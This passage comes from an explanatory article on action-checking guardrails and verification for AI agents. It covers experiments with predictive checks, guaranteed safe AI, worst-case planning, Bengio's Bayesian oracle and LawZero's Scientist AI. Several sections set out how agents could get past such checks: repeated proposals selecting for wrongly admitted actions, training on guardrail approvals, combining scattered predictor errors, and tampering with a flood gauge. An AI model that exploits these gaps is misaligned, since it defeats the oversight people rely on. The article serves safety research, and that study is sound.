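Binding checks improved safety for all four agents here, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. Runs with the checks also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as runs without prediction. In the household tasks, the checks used about 3.2 times as many and helped only one agent. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini and fell for the other three.

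Some of these differences may be chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the advisory model in the household tasks, yet its share of safe successes was 22.0% when the model was available and 27.5% with no prediction. There is stronger evidence that advice lowered Qwen's safety score in the digital workflows. When Zhao and colleagues tried two other models as advisers, the score also fell, by 5.9 and 4.8 points. Binding checks with those models raised it by only 2.7 and 3.7 points.

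Agents consulted the advisory model in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks. They changed their proposed action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of correction from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. In one case, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further. A human overseer could make the same mistake, and the guardrail would then make them less careful.

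### What the predictions missed

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven language models as predictors on recorded tasks. Each model had to predict whether the proposed action would break a rule, and whether any of the next few actions would break one. The second prediction covered the next five actions in the digital workflows and the next two in the household tasks.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most risky actions. If 5 actions in 100 are risky and a model flags only one of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 96%, but its recall, the share of risky actions it flags, is only 20%. Zhao and colleagues often found high accuracy together with low recall. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, although for some it rose again at later steps. To judge a risk five actions ahead, a model also has to guess what the agent will do in between,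 so the drop doesn't only reflect how well it predicts consequences.

Wang and colleagues describe one way that a good predictor can be a poor safety check. A learned model keeps the information that helps with its task, so it can discard a fact that doesn't matter for the task but determines whether an action is safe.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions that Qwen received in the binding setting. Replacing the explanation with unrelated text raised Qwen's safety score by 3.5 points and lowered its completion score by 10.5, compared with normal feedback. They take this as evidence that the agent doesn't base its decisions on what the predictions mean.

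But four of the five kinds of corruption did not change the predictor's verdict on whether the action was risky, so the gate could keep blocking the same kinds of action. These results suggest that most of the protection came from the blocking, while the explanations helped the agent find another way to finish the task. The fifth kind also reversed the verdict. Qwen's safety score then rose to 90.1, but its completion score was only 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few opportunities to break a rule.

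Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with real results by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with forecasts, so errors in predicting the results of single actions don't seem to have limited the guardrail. Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from several actions together.

### Agents that search for what the check misses

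All these tests measured ordinary errors. Nobody trained the agents to get past the check, and Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent is not malicious. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attacks in *False Prophets* and induced mispredictions in up to 95% of cases in some categories.

Even without an attacker, returning rejected actions for revision creates some selection for actions that the guardrail wrongly admits. If a guardrail wrongly admits 5% of harmful proposals and judges each one independently, an agent that keeps making harmful proposals has a 23% chance of getting at least one through after 5 proposals and a 64% chance after 20. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk, and a developer could call in a person when the agent reaches the limit. If developers also trained the agent on the guardrail's approvals, it would learn to make the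 kinds of proposals that the guardrail wrongly admits.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want a proof that an action is acceptably safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a **safety specification**, which says which effects are acceptable
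- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the specification at the reservoir requires a flood risk below 1%. A verifier using a correct world model would pass plan A and reject plan B, but one using the misinformed overseer's model would pass plan B with a valid proof. The proof covers only the modelled world, so it protects the valley only if the model is right or its error is known to be small.

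Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a verified policy will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, and the misinformed overseer would set it far too low.

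The conditions are easiest to meet in narrow technical tasks. For example, when an AI system translates a program into another programming language, the world model used to verify that the program still does the same thing mainly has to describe the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do.

People and biology are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. This removes the need to predict exactly what people will do, but fewer useful plans will pass as the set grows. A plan for the reservoir might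 not pass if the model allows the operators to open or close any gate at any time.

A broader objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. They also argue that an AI system could pose a serious danger to humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate enough models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

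The argument from dangerous AI systems is the weakest of these replies. It is evidence that good prediction is possible, but not that people could inspect the model making the predictions. Also, an agent only needs to predict what matters to its plan, while a safety model has to cover every serious harm the plan might cause. Making assumptions explicit is an advantage, but a formal proof based on them could lead an overseer to trust them too much.

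*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites early work in which researchers could measure the error the simplification introduced, but the combined system is still a research goal.

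The specification can also limit these checks. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Some policies meet this condition, and developers can enforce those exactly. The theorem doesn't cover how often guardrails fail in practice.

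### Planning for the worst case

An overseer who doesn't know which world model is right can plan with a set of them. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the combination of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards that reinforcement learning uses. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner has a set U of possible transition models and chooses the policy π that achieves

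max over π of [ min over T in U of J(π; T, R) ].

The planner calculates each policy's worst-case value, which is its lowest value under any model in U, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. If the true dynamics are in U, the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case value. If they are outside U but differ from one of its models by at most δ, then by the simulation lemma the true value is at least the worst-case value minus the bound B.

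At the reservoir, the planner still chooses plan B if U allows flood risks of at most 0.2% for that plan. If U allows risks up to 10%, the worst case for plan B is −5 and the planner chooses plan A. In worst-case planning, only one model needs to have the true risk, unlike in training on the average of many simulated worlds.

This approach can reject a good plan because of one overly pessimistic model. If U also allowed a 5% flood risk for plan A, that plan's worst-case value would be −1, and the planner would leave the reservoir empty instead, for a value of 0. To keep the calculation manageable, standard methods find the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action, which can combine errors that could never occur together. Penalizing uncertainty during planning serves a similar purpose and doesn't require a set of models fixed in advance.

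### Weighting models by their plausibility

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) weights each model in the set by its probability given the data so far. A guardrail can use these weights to average the models' forecasts of harm.

Suppose a guardrail gives a weight of 95% to a model that puts plan B's flood risk at 0.1%, and 5% to the true model, which puts it at 10%. The average is about 0.6%, so plan B passes a limit of 1%. The average does contain some information about the true risk, because it is at least as large as the true model's own contribution to it. If w is the weight of the true model,

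true risk ≤ average risk / w.

Here that gives 0.6% / 0.05, or about 12%, which is correctly above 10%. But nobody knows which model is true, so nobody knows w. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δ times the true model's weight before any data arrived. If δ and the initial weight are both 5%, the guardrail has to multiply the average by 400. The bound is then above 100%, which makes it uninformative.

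A more useful rule uses the highest forecast of harm from any model that is still plausible. The guardrail ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's initial weight, the probability that the true model always stays in this set is at least 1 − δ. As long as the true model is in the set, the highest forecast is an upper limit on the true risk.

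With the same 5% figures, α must be below 0.0025. The model with the 10% flood risk stays in the set, so the guardrail rejects plan B. But a far-fetched model with a weight of 0.3% also stays in, and if it predicts that plan A will flood the valley, the guardrail rejects plan A too.

Both bounds require the true model to have some weight at the start. The misinformed overseer, who is certain of the 0.1%, gives no weight to the 10% model, and no amount of data will change that. If the true model is missing and the observations are independent, the weight moves to the models that fit the data best. If the record covers only ordinary years, those models could all be wrong about floods.

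The data may also fail to distinguish harm from a record of harm. As long as the downstream gauge works, "the valley flooded" and "the gauge recorded a flood" fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues note that a cautious enough set of interpretations would include both. If the correct one also counts tampering with the gauge as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to disable the gauge.

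They tested these rules in a small game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average payoffs, and an explosion ended the game if a payoff was too high. The guardrail considered up to 1,024 possible models. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious rule performed much like the simple average. The game therefore gave little reason to prefer the cautious rule, even though the guardrail's models always included the true one, which is the condition real overseers will find hardest to meet.

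Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for errors in a learned risk estimate and how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, and that could be used as a guardrail for agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched the organization LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. PR Newswire reported that Canada and Germany have since jointly promised funding that could reach several times that amount.

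*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out LawZero's current safety argument. The Predictor learns from data that separates facts from claims. If a newspaper prints that a dam is safe, the data records that the newspaper said so, and the Predictor must estimate whether the dam really is safe. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it gives the Predictor no direct incentive to steer events. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted chance of harm too much.

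The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Developers could get many different Predictors with the same training error. Before training favours some over others, a certain share of the Predictors at each level of error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, but they have not measured R or C for a real system.

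The theorem defines danger relative to the best forecast that the data and starting assumptions support, which may be wrong. If the data and assumptions supported a flood risk estimate of 0.1%, the Predictor could honestly approve plan B without contradicting the theorem. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

They also leave adversarial queries to future work, which matters if the Predictor is used to check another agent. They treat coordinated errors as unlikely to arise by chance, but an agent that searches for plans whose risks the Predictor underestimates could find scattered errors and combine them.

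*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a filter can't reliably block all harmful prompts to a more powerful AI system. It also raises the question of why anyone would still use an untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks. The 2026 design partly answers this by putting any goal-directed behaviour into explicit code that calls the Predictor and passes its outputs through the guardrail. Developers might then not need a separate untrusted agent, but the theorem doesn't cover the safety of agents built this way.

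As of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had specified what separating facts from claims must achieve, but they still had no complete algorithm for doing it.
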